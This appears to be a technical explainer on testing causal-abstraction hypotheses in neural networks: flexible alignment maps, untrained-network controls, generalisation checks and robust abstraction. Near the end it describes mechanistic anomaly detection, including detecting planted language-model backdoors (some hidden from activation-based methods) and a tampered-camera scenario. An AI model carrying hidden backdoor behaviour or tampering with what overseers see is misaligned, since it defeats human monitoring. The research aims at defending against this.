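5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The third assumption can fail in language models because some tokens may never be able to get the highest score, but earlier work suggests this is rare.

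### How the proof works

A tiny network shows the idea. It receives two bits, a and b, and has two hidden neurons, h1 = a and h2 = b. It outputs 1 if h1 is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it simply copies a and never uses b. A false hypothesis is that it computes V = a XOR b and then outputs V XOR b, which also equals a. A swap on V should therefore give the output

a′ XOR b′ XOR b,

where a′ and b′ come from the source.

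We can build an alignment map that makes this hypothesis pass. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 0 to 3, and have the map send the hidden state of input n to the new coordinates (n, n). Either coordinate then identifies the input. If we assign the first coordinate to V, τ can look up V's value in a list that gives 0 for inputs 0 and 3, and 1 for inputs 1 and 2.

A swap on V then produces the coordinates (m, n), where m is the number of the source and n that of the base. If m and n differ, no input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which activations they stand for. We set h1 to the output that the hypothesis predicts and h2 to 10 + 4m + n. Because h2 is different for every pair, the map stays invertible.

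| Base | Source | Predicted output | New coordinates | Activations after the swap | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 14) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 22) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (2, 3) | (0, 21) | 0 |

All 16 swaps pass, and an invertible function on the plane can easily match these 16 points. The map does the entire XOR calculation, because the network uses only the bit a. In the first and third rows, the swap changes the output even though the base and source have the same a.

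No linear map could do this. With (0, 0) as the base, swaps from (0, 1) and (1, 0) must each raise h1 above 0.5. When the source is (1, 1), a linear map would add the two effects and raise h1 above 1, but the predicted output for that swap is 0.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. In each layer that contains a high-level variable, the map gives the states new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole state. The coordinate left over in each layer still records the base after a swap has replaced all the others. The mixed coordinates are therefore enough to determine what the high-level model would output, and under the third assumption, some activations make the network give that output.

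The proof needs different activations for every mixed state, and it relies on the restriction to states produced by inputs to find them. If the inputs are countable, so are the swaps, including nested ones. But uncountably many settings of the activations produce each output, because when one output scores strictly highest, a small enough change to the activations leaves it highest. There is therefore always an unused setting for the map to use. This counting argument doesn't apply to the full claim, which covers uncountably many interventions, and the theorem leaves open whether a flexible map can satisfy that claim too.

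Real computers store only finitely many values, so the proof doesn't apply to them literally. A single 32-bit coordinate can't identify each of the 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, but five can, and a layer of 768 activations can represent far more states than there are swaps to satisfy.

The fifth assumption matters because no map can influence a swap in which the base and source are the same input. Such a swap changes nothing, so the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its ordinary answer. If that answer is wrong, the swap fails.

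### Passing with an untrained network

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. They compared three kinds:

- the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap
- a linear map, of the kind that DAS learns
- a non-linear map made from a reversible network, a neural network whose calculation can be run backwards exactly.

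The first experiment used hierarchical equality, a task that compares two pairs of objects, each a vector of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and reached over 99% accuracy. For each high-level model, the map was trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 others.

The identity map generally did worst. The linear map did well in the first layer but much worse in the third, as in the original DAS experiments. This difference disappeared when the map was a ten-layer reversible network, and the hypothesis that the tested network computes both equality relations scored close to 100% in every layer. So the drop under linear maps may show where the relations stop being linearly encoded, but it doesn't show where the tested network loses the information.

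Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for a location that has no effect. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they break its fifth assumption. The map can still succeed because a test on random vectors almost never pairs an input with itself, so the map affects almost every swap and can perform the calculation that the network can't.

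One hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons until later, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This seems to contradict the theorem, since the network solves the task and its layers appear to keep all the information about the input. The non-linear map scored at most 55% even on its training swaps. But when Sutter and colleagues reduced the training set to 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them. A suitable map probably exists but is too complicated for a reversible network of that size.

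Distances between hidden states help explain why. In the first layer, the closest states for pairs of inputs with the same values for both relations were about 0.0006 apart. For pairs that differed in at least one relation, the smallest distance was about 0.011, almost 20 times as large. The network gave similar states to inputs that it could treat alike, so a map could only distinguish their first objects by using tiny differences.

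In the second task, which involves two named people, a language model has to give the name that hasn't been repeated. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the first and second name. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the dimensions in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training.

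Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the hypothesis reached a near-perfect IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. Its IIA fell after training in the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made it harder for the map to recover the necessary information.

The results for the 410-million-parameter model depend heavily on the size of the map. The model started to learn the task around training step 3,000.

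| Alignment map | When the IIA was near-perfect |
|---|---|
| Linear | Only towards the end of training |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Later in training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Almost throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 8 layers | At every step, including before training |

The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the eight-layer map's IIA didn't depend on whether the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map better reflects what the model computes, but say that they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so this map may also have learned part of the task.

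These maps were sometimes hard to train. Some searches made no progress for thousands of steps before the score suddenly rose. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random starting points, and failed to find an alignment in one of them even though it had learned the task. They attribute this to the training of the map. With a flexible map, both high and low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a hypothesis is correct.

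### Several algorithms for one network

In the experiments on untrained networks, the hypothesis was clearly false. In a trained network it is harder to say which of several hypotheses is true, so Sutter and colleagues built networks for which they knew the answer. Each input consisted of three pairs of vectors. If P, Q and R record whether the first, second and third pair match, two formulas give the right output:

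- (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R)
- Q AND (P OR R).

The two formulas are equal by the distributive law but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula. During training, they swapped fixed groups of neurons in its second layer and adjusted the weights until the network responded as that formula predicts. They trained another network the same way to use the second formula.

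The identity and linear maps distinguished the two cases. In the network that used the first formula, that formula had an IIA of about 100% in the second layer, and the second formula had about 75%. In the second network, the second formula scored about 100% and the first about 65%. With a non-linear map, the differences almost disappeared, and both formulas scored 100% in the second network.

This problem is more serious than the one with untrained networks because it would affect even a researcher who had done everything else properly. Even when the network solves the task and the test swaps are new, testing an untrained network would show only that the map is flexible, not which formula is right. Li and colleagues faced the same kind of choice in their logic task. Their best evidence for one formula over another was that an intermediate variable had a nearly perfect linear alignment. With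 a flexible enough non-linear map, the other formula's variables might have aligned just as well.

High-level models aren't unique even without such flexible maps. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment map can connect the same two causal models. In the AND network, for example, a rotation that was off by a few degrees still passed every swap.

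Some of this flexibility is harmless. A model with both equality relations and a model with only the left one can both be correct, and two rotations a few degrees apart lead to the same explanation. Flexibility is a problem when the models disagree about the steps, as the two formulas do, because a high score for one then isn't evidence against the other.

### Keeping the map linear

One response is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the proof, which relies on treating each mixed state separately, and it prevented the false XOR hypothesis from passing in the network that copies a bit. Another reason to require linear maps is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use a variable that is stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite many variables that researchers have found with linear methods, including sentiment, arithmetic and the state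 of a game. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly.

Smaller networks sometimes store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position, so several symbols can share the same directions. A linear search would miss this, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track the sequence. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the problem that linear maps can miss real variables, while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there.

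Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there, as parasite features show. Sutter and colleagues later proved conditions under which an invertible linear map can always create one. Suppose that one direction separates the inputs and a second controls the output, and that a swap shifts the state along the second by k times the difference between the base and source along the first. The shift has to meet two requirements:

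- When the base and source differ in the feature, the shift must be large enough to change the output.
- When they have the same value of the feature, any small difference between them must not change the output.

A suitable k exists if inputs with the same value are close enough together along the first direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, a rotation can't make k greater than one half. An invertible linear map doesn't have this limit because it can stretch the space. This is why allowing maps only slightly more general than rotations made parasite features much easier to find. Sutter and colleagues separately proved that these features can also be found with rotations, but only under stricter conditions.

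Mueller and colleagues had failed to align the carry in two-digit addition with Llama-3.1 8B using rotations. Sutter and colleagues added one step, an arbitrary invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps began to work. This result is worrying because the hypothesis is plausible, so a researcher could easily have concluded that Llama has a carry variable after all.

To find out what the map had done, they moved prompts to different points in the plane formed by those two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with a carry differed from prompts without one along one diagonal, but moving a prompt along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For comparison, they aligned the grammatical number of a sentence's subject in a model that does use it to choose the verb. In that model, the inputs already lay in the parts of the plane that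 produced the matching verb.

Removing the carry plane from Llama's activations lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the plane is unused, but such a small drop would be surprising if Llama relied on the plane for carrying. The same kind of map could also connect the carry to changes other than 10, which makes its success with 10 much less impressive. Llama might still represent the carry in a non-linear form that none of these tests would detect.

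### Testing the map on new inputs

Another response is to require the map to work on inputs that weren't used to learn it. The map in the proof depends on complete knowledge of the network and every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

In the main experiment with sentences about two people, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the results didn't separate the trained model from the untrained one. When the test data used different names, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

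This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use non-linear maps, but testing on new inputs won't always be enough. Every test vector was new in both the hierarchical equality and distributive law tasks, yet the map still exceeded 80% on an untrained network in the first, and both formulas passed in the second. A map that memorises particular names will fail on different ones, but a map that has learned what it means for two vectors to be equal can apply this to new vectors, whether or not the network computes equality.

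So it matters how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Ideally, they require something that the network can do but that the map could not have learned from its training data. When the inputs were names, the trained model had already learned many that were absent from that data. An equivalent test is harder to devise when the inputs are random vectors and the task is a simple relation between them.

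### Whether a pass explains the network

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but not the conclusion that it makes causal abstraction empty. They think a network can be said to implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense, under any translation at all. On the account of causation they favour, an explanation should describe what would happen if things were different and how someone could change the result. A successful alignment does this because we can use it to intervene on the network so that it behaves as though we had changed one variable of the algorithm and left the others alone.

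They don't think that every implementation in this sense is a good explanation. One of their examples is a variant of the circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. The variant has a part D1 that checks whether A1 and A2 are equal, and another part D2 that works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, so D1 has no effect. Now re-express the two parts as

B1 = D1

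B2 = 1 if D1 and D2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

This change of variables is invertible, and it turns the variant into the original circuit. If all four inputs are 0, then B1, B2 and the output are all 1. Changing B1 to 0 while keeping B2 at 1 means setting both D1 and D2 to 0, so the output becomes 0, as it would in the original. The idle part D1 now appears to do half of the comparison.

Many people would say that the variant doesn't really use the original method. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about explanation, not implementation. When we explain a system, we have usually seen a small sample of its behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs, or after more training. The algorithm is unlikely to help us predict this if the translation is foreign to the way the system works. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore expect the right restrictions on maps to vary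 with the system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

They also say that such maps are hard to find in practice, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the hypothesis about the first object's identity, but in the experiments reversible networks learned several other alignments almost perfectly, some of them with untrained models.

Untrained models are also a problem for the argument from control. A researcher with the right map can make an untrained Pythia model respond to swaps as though it had a variable for the order of the names. But the model can't do the task by itself, so the researcher is controlling the model and the map together. Geiger, Harding and Icard could reply that this is still control, and that nobody claimed it was a good explanation. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what "implement" means. Both would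 reject a high IIA under an unrestricted map as an explanation of how the network works.

### Making the map part of the result

If the meaning of a score depends on the alignment map, researchers have to report the map with the score. Claiming that the network computes both relations under a rotation is stronger than claiming that it does so under an eight-layer reversible network, even if both claims have an IIA of 99%.

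The most direct control is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network, as in the original DAS experiments, with the same kind of map, number of swaps and division into training and test data. When the untrained Pythia models scored almost 100%, a score of 100% for a trained model provided no evidence that training had produced the variable. But training can also make the map harder to fit, as it did in the two smallest models, so a trained network might still contain the variable even if it scores no higher than its untrained copy.

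A second control is to fit a rival algorithm to the trained network with the same kind of map. In the distributive law task, this would have exposed the problem, but testing an untrained network would not have. It also helps to report the network's ordinary accuracy on the test inputs, or to include some swaps whose base and source are the same, because no map can improve the score on those swaps, however flexible it is.

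Researchers can also choose the map's type and size before they see any results, so that nobody keeps adding layers until a favourite hypothesis passes. A stricter option is to fix the map itself, for example by swapping whole neurons, or by learning the map on one set of inputs and then freezing it for a different set. A map chosen without using the high-level model can't contain that model's calculation. But it may miss a variable that the network uses, as the search over whole neurons did in hierarchical equality.

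When no single map is clearly right, researchers can report IIA for a range of maps, from whole neurons through rotations and other linear maps to reversible networks of increasing size. They should report the untrained network's scores as well. A hypothesis has good support if it passes with a simple map while its rivals and the untrained network need a much more complex one. If they all start to pass at about the same map size, the scores probably reflect the map's flexibility.

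Researchers have not agreed on how to use such a curve to decide whether a network implements a causal model. Those who used probes faced the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the network. As Sutter and colleagues recount, some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, others plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and others counted the information needed to describe it. None of these proposals settled how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. The question is also open for alignment maps, and the answer may depend on how far from the original inputs the explanation has to work.

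## What a pass says about inputs outside the data

Two networks that behave identically in every run of a data-restricted check get the same score, even if one follows the high-level model on all other inputs and the other on none. Adding more swaps between the same inputs or using a simpler alignment map doesn't remove this limit. Anyone who expects a hypothesis to hold on new inputs needs evidence besides the score.

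### Mechanisms that are inactive on the data

The simplest case is a neuron that has one value on all the data and another value elsewhere. Suppose we add a neuron G to the hand-built three-digit adder, so that it outputs H1 + H2 − G. The dataset contains only the 220 triples whose digits add up to at most 9. We can define G in two ways:

- In the *H1-capped adder*, G is H1 − 9 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
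- In the *total-capped adder*, G is H1 + H2 − 9 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

G is 0 on all 220 triples in both networks, so both give the right sum on those triples. On (7, 8, 0), which is outside the data, both output 9 instead of 15.

Swaps reveal the problem only in the total-capped adder. In the H1-capped adder, H1 is at most 9 on every source, so G stays at 0 and every swap passes, although the network gets 450 of the 1,000 possible triples wrong. In the total-capped adder, take (0, 0, 9) as the base and (4, 5, 0) as the source. A swap on S1 makes H1 and H2 both 9, so G is also 9. The network outputs 9, but the high-level model predicts 18. About 20% of all swaps on S1 fail this way.

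Both inputs in that swap are from the data, but the swap gives H1, H2 and G the values they have on (4, 5, 9), which isn't. Swaps can therefore reveal a mechanism that responds to an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, but not one that responds only to an unfamiliar value. But a failed swap doesn't always correspond to a real input. In the adder with a spare copy of its input, for example, no input could produce the conflict that made swaps fail. For the total-capped adder, running the network on (4, 5, 9) itself would show that the problem is real.

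Other tests differ in what they catch:

- Causal scrubbing misses both caps, because its replacements leave x + y and z unchanged.
- A local consistency test also misses both if all its activations come from the same input. If they come from separate inputs, it can catch the cap on the total.
- Setting H1 to 15 by hand exposes both caps, as long as τ covers that value. A map built only from the data would not.

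Reading the weights would also work here, and so would running either network on (7, 8, 0).

Trained networks can have similar gaps. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as balancing parentheses and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal representations and compared the results with the originals. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes the original generalised and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better.

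*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason this can happen. In a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two directions of greatest variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance unless at least four directions were kept. A simplified description can therefore work well on easy inputs while omitting something that matters on harder ones.

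### Whether an explanation carries over in practice

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the problem to testing a child. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child uses a general method, it should also work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that whatever represented "same" did so only within a limited domain, though the original explanation could still be right about faces.

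In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether known mechanisms help predict when a language model will answer correctly. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, and changed the prompts for each in two ways that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy.

They used DAS to align a high-level variable on ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, then has four steps:

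1. Run the model on a new prompt and record its answer and the activations in the aligned subspace.
2. Copy those activations into runs on several of the ordinary prompts.
3. Use the high-level model to predict the output of each swap, with the variable's value taken from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it.
4. Score the new prompt by how well the outputs match the predictions.

In the task of naming the person who isn't repeated, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name. If the model gives the first name on a new prompt, copying the aligned activations from that prompt into the ordinary prompts should make it give the first name there too. We can test this without knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

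Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness from its activations. The table shows one change from each task. Its last three columns give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column uses the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at last token of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
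|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a price is in a range; new currency symbol | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name isn't repeated; Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city; examples only from Suriname | 90%, 72% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions; added option says A is correct | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter; reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

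Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was clearest when the change caused many errors. With examples only from Vietnam, accuracy on the city task fell by one percentage point, and the confidence method and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples only from Suriname, the confidence method's score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

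Here, a pass on ordinary prompts was useful mainly as a basis for further checks. The results don't show that it guarantees a pass on changed prompts. Accuracy fell after every change, and the method ran new swaps with each changed prompt. But the alignment carried over and still picked out the variable well enough to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A higher IIA does not always make an alignment more useful. Huang and colleagues found that, on ordinary prompts, alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but only until the IIA was close to 100%. Some representations in earlier layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

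The advantage also depends on how much of the task the high-level model explains. The high-level model for the exam questions described only the multiple-choice format, not the law or algebra needed to answer them. On ordinary exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785.

Other evidence, such as the test on new names by Sutter and colleagues, is more limited. Muratore and Mathis tested whether their alignments for multiple-choice questions still worked when the answers were written differently. When both base and source had lower-case labels, every learned alignment scored 100%.

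Sometimes an alignment fails on new inputs because it never worked on the inputs used to choose it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the carry in problems with four-digit numbers, in two versions of a language model. On 64 held-out pairs, swaps gave the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The scores were also low on the pairs used to choose the alignments, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had not found a successful alignment in either version.

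### Distributionally robust abstraction

Researchers can try to learn an abstraction map that works across a range of distributions, instead of testing new inputs one at a time. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) do this in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* for causal models in which each variable is a function of its parents plus random noise. They call the noise distribution the *environment*. Earlier learning methods assume a single environment, so their maps can fail when it changes.

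Their method, DiRoCA, considers every environment within a distance ε of the one estimated from the data. The distance is a version of the earth mover's distance that uses squared distances. The method then looks for the map T that solves

minimise over T: the largest average error in any environment within ε,

where the average is over interventions. The error is the mismatch between intervening in the detailed model and then translating, and carrying out the matching intervention in the coarse model.

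The algorithm alternates between shifting the noise samples, within a fixed bound ε, to increase the current map's error and adjusting the map to reduce that error. When ε is 0, this reduces to learning a map for one environment. As ε grows without limit, it approaches learning a map that works in every possible environment, which can't be done from a finite set of them.

The choice of distance determines which changes the method covers. Moving a share q of the samples by a distance d changes the environment by at most √q × d. With ε = 1, the method covers moving one sample in 10,000 by 100 units, but not moving every sample by 2 units in the same direction. The guarantee limits only the average error, so the error on a rare input can still be large.

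Felekis and colleagues tested DiRoCA on small simulations, data from battery manufacturing, and coloured images of digits. The table compares DiRoCA with the same kind of learning at ε = 0. Errors in different rows are on different scales, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

| Test | ε = 0 | ε from theory | Best ε tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing, added noise | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
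| Coloured digits, added noise | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |
| Coloured digits, rotated by 30° | 1,780.9% | 101.7% | 28.0% |
| Lung-cancer simulation, some interventions matched wrongly | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |

The improvement on the digits is very large, although another method that ignores changes of environment had an error of only 470.7 on the noisy digits. The difference for batteries is small compared with the variation between tests. The results for the best ε are also too favourable, because Felekis and colleagues chose it by its performance in each setting. With the ε recommended by their theory, the relative error on rotated digits was about 100%. On the usual definitions of relative error, a method that gave the same answer for every image could do about as well.

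Protection can also make the map worse. In the linear simulations, the unprotected map was slightly better when there was little or no added noise. In the last row of the table, protection with the theoretical ε made the map much worse than no protection.

This setting is still far from a large language model. Felekis and colleagues use linear maps and assume that each model's causal graph is known or can be accurately estimated, and that the matching between interventions is known. Each variable in their setting has its own independent noise, whereas a network's input fully determines its hidden activations, and the words in a sentence depend on one another.

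The theory also scales badly with the number of variables. For a model with more than two variables, the ε needed to cover the true environment shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables. Halving ε therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 64 times as many for the lung-cancer simulation, with its six variables, and about 10^231 times as many for a layer of 768 activations. Testing an abstraction on the worst plausible distribution could still be useful for networks, but the guarantees would need different assumptions.

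### Using a failed explanation as an alarm

An explanation that fails outside the data can be useful if the failure is easy to detect. In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, researchers explain a network's behaviour on trusted inputs, then flag any new input on which the explanation fails. The aim is to catch outputs that look normal but come from an unusual mechanism.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with an AI that predicts what a camera will show inside a vault containing a diamond. The camera normally shows the diamond because the diamond is still there, but it could also show one because someone tampered with the camera. The proposal is to find the reason for the prediction on examples without tampering, then check whether the same reason applies to a new input. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a similar procedure, in which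 researchers find features of the activations that explain good performance on normal data, then flag an input if those features can't explain good performance on it.

A test that is too strict can defeat this purpose. Suppose the trusted inputs for the total-capped adder are the 220 triples that add up to at most 9. The explanation S2 = S1 + w predicts 18 for (4, 5, 9), but the network outputs 9, so the detector flags the input. Swaps between trusted inputs would have rejected this explanation, however. A researcher who revised it until every swap passed would end up with

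S2 = the smaller of S1 + w and 9.

This is a better description of the network, but it correctly predicts the output of 9, so the detector no longer flags (4, 5, 9). To pass the strict test, the explanation had to include the mechanism that the detector was supposed to catch.

If a test is too weak, the explanation it accepts may never fail on a new input. Causal scrubbing, for example, accepts an explanation that copies the whole input forward. Even a reasonable explanation can be too general. If the explanation is only that the AI predicts whatever the camera will show, it still holds when someone has tampered with the camera. An explanation that is too narrow would fail on harmless inputs just because they are new.

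Detectors tested so far mostly use statistical measures of whether a new input resembles the trusted ones, not high-level causal models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names that led to correct answers, then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

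The best average score was 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score 0.5. These detectors also had access to the unlabelled test data. Results varied greatly between tasks, and no detector worked well on every model and task. For Llama, average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger activates. They made many small random changes to a network's weights and measured how each change affected its loss on trusted examples and on a new input. If the two losses rose and fell together, the network was probably using the same mechanism for both. If a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact, the loss on an input that triggers it should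 respond mostly to weight changes that barely affect the trusted examples, so the correlation should be weaker.

The detectors scored at least 0.98 on the language-model backdoors tested, including in models modified to hide the backdoor from methods that examine activations. This suggests that mechanisms inactive on trusted data can be detected when they become active. But most of these tests used deliberately planted backdoors, and mechanisms that arise naturally may be less distinct.

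### Re-running the check on other inputs

A score is easier to interpret if researchers state which inputs and swaps their claim covers. For the H1-capped adder, they could report that every swap passed among triples whose digits add up to at most 9. The claim would be false without that limit on the sum.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends defining the score as an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The choice of interventions can matter as much as the choice of inputs. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed about 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

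Researchers can then repeat the check on *slices*, groups of inputs that are rare in the data or differ from it in some known way. The alignment should stay fixed at first, because refitting it to each slice would hide whether the original alignment carries over. Swaps between the original data and a slice can also help locate a failure:

- With a source from the slice and an ordinary base, a swap tests whether the network stores the variable in the usual way on the new input.
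- With an ordinary source and a base from the slice, it tests whether the network uses the variable in the usual way there.

For the H1-capped adder, the triples with x + y above 9 are a useful slice. Every swap on S1 fails when the source comes from this slice and passes when only the base comes from it, so the fault is specific to large values of S1. If the fixed alignment fails but a newly fitted one passes, the network may store the variable elsewhere on those inputs. The new alignment then needs the same controls as any other.

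Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. If they simply averaged the results, the score would be too low for the original distribution. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by

(probability under the stated distribution) / (probability under the sampling method actually used).

If at least 70% of the sampling still follows the stated distribution, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single result can dominate the average. The method's confidence intervals remain valid when researchers check results repeatedly and stop early. Asiaee found that targeted sampling was better for detecting failures than for confirming a high score, and noted that none of these intervals can show whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

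Each slice needs its own score, reported with the same supporting figures as the original check. In the H1-capped adder, swaps on S1 with sources drawn evenly from all 1,000 triples pass 55% of the time, which is low enough to reveal a problem. If sources with x + y above 9 made up only 1% of the data, the overall score would be 99%, even though every swap from those sources would still fail.
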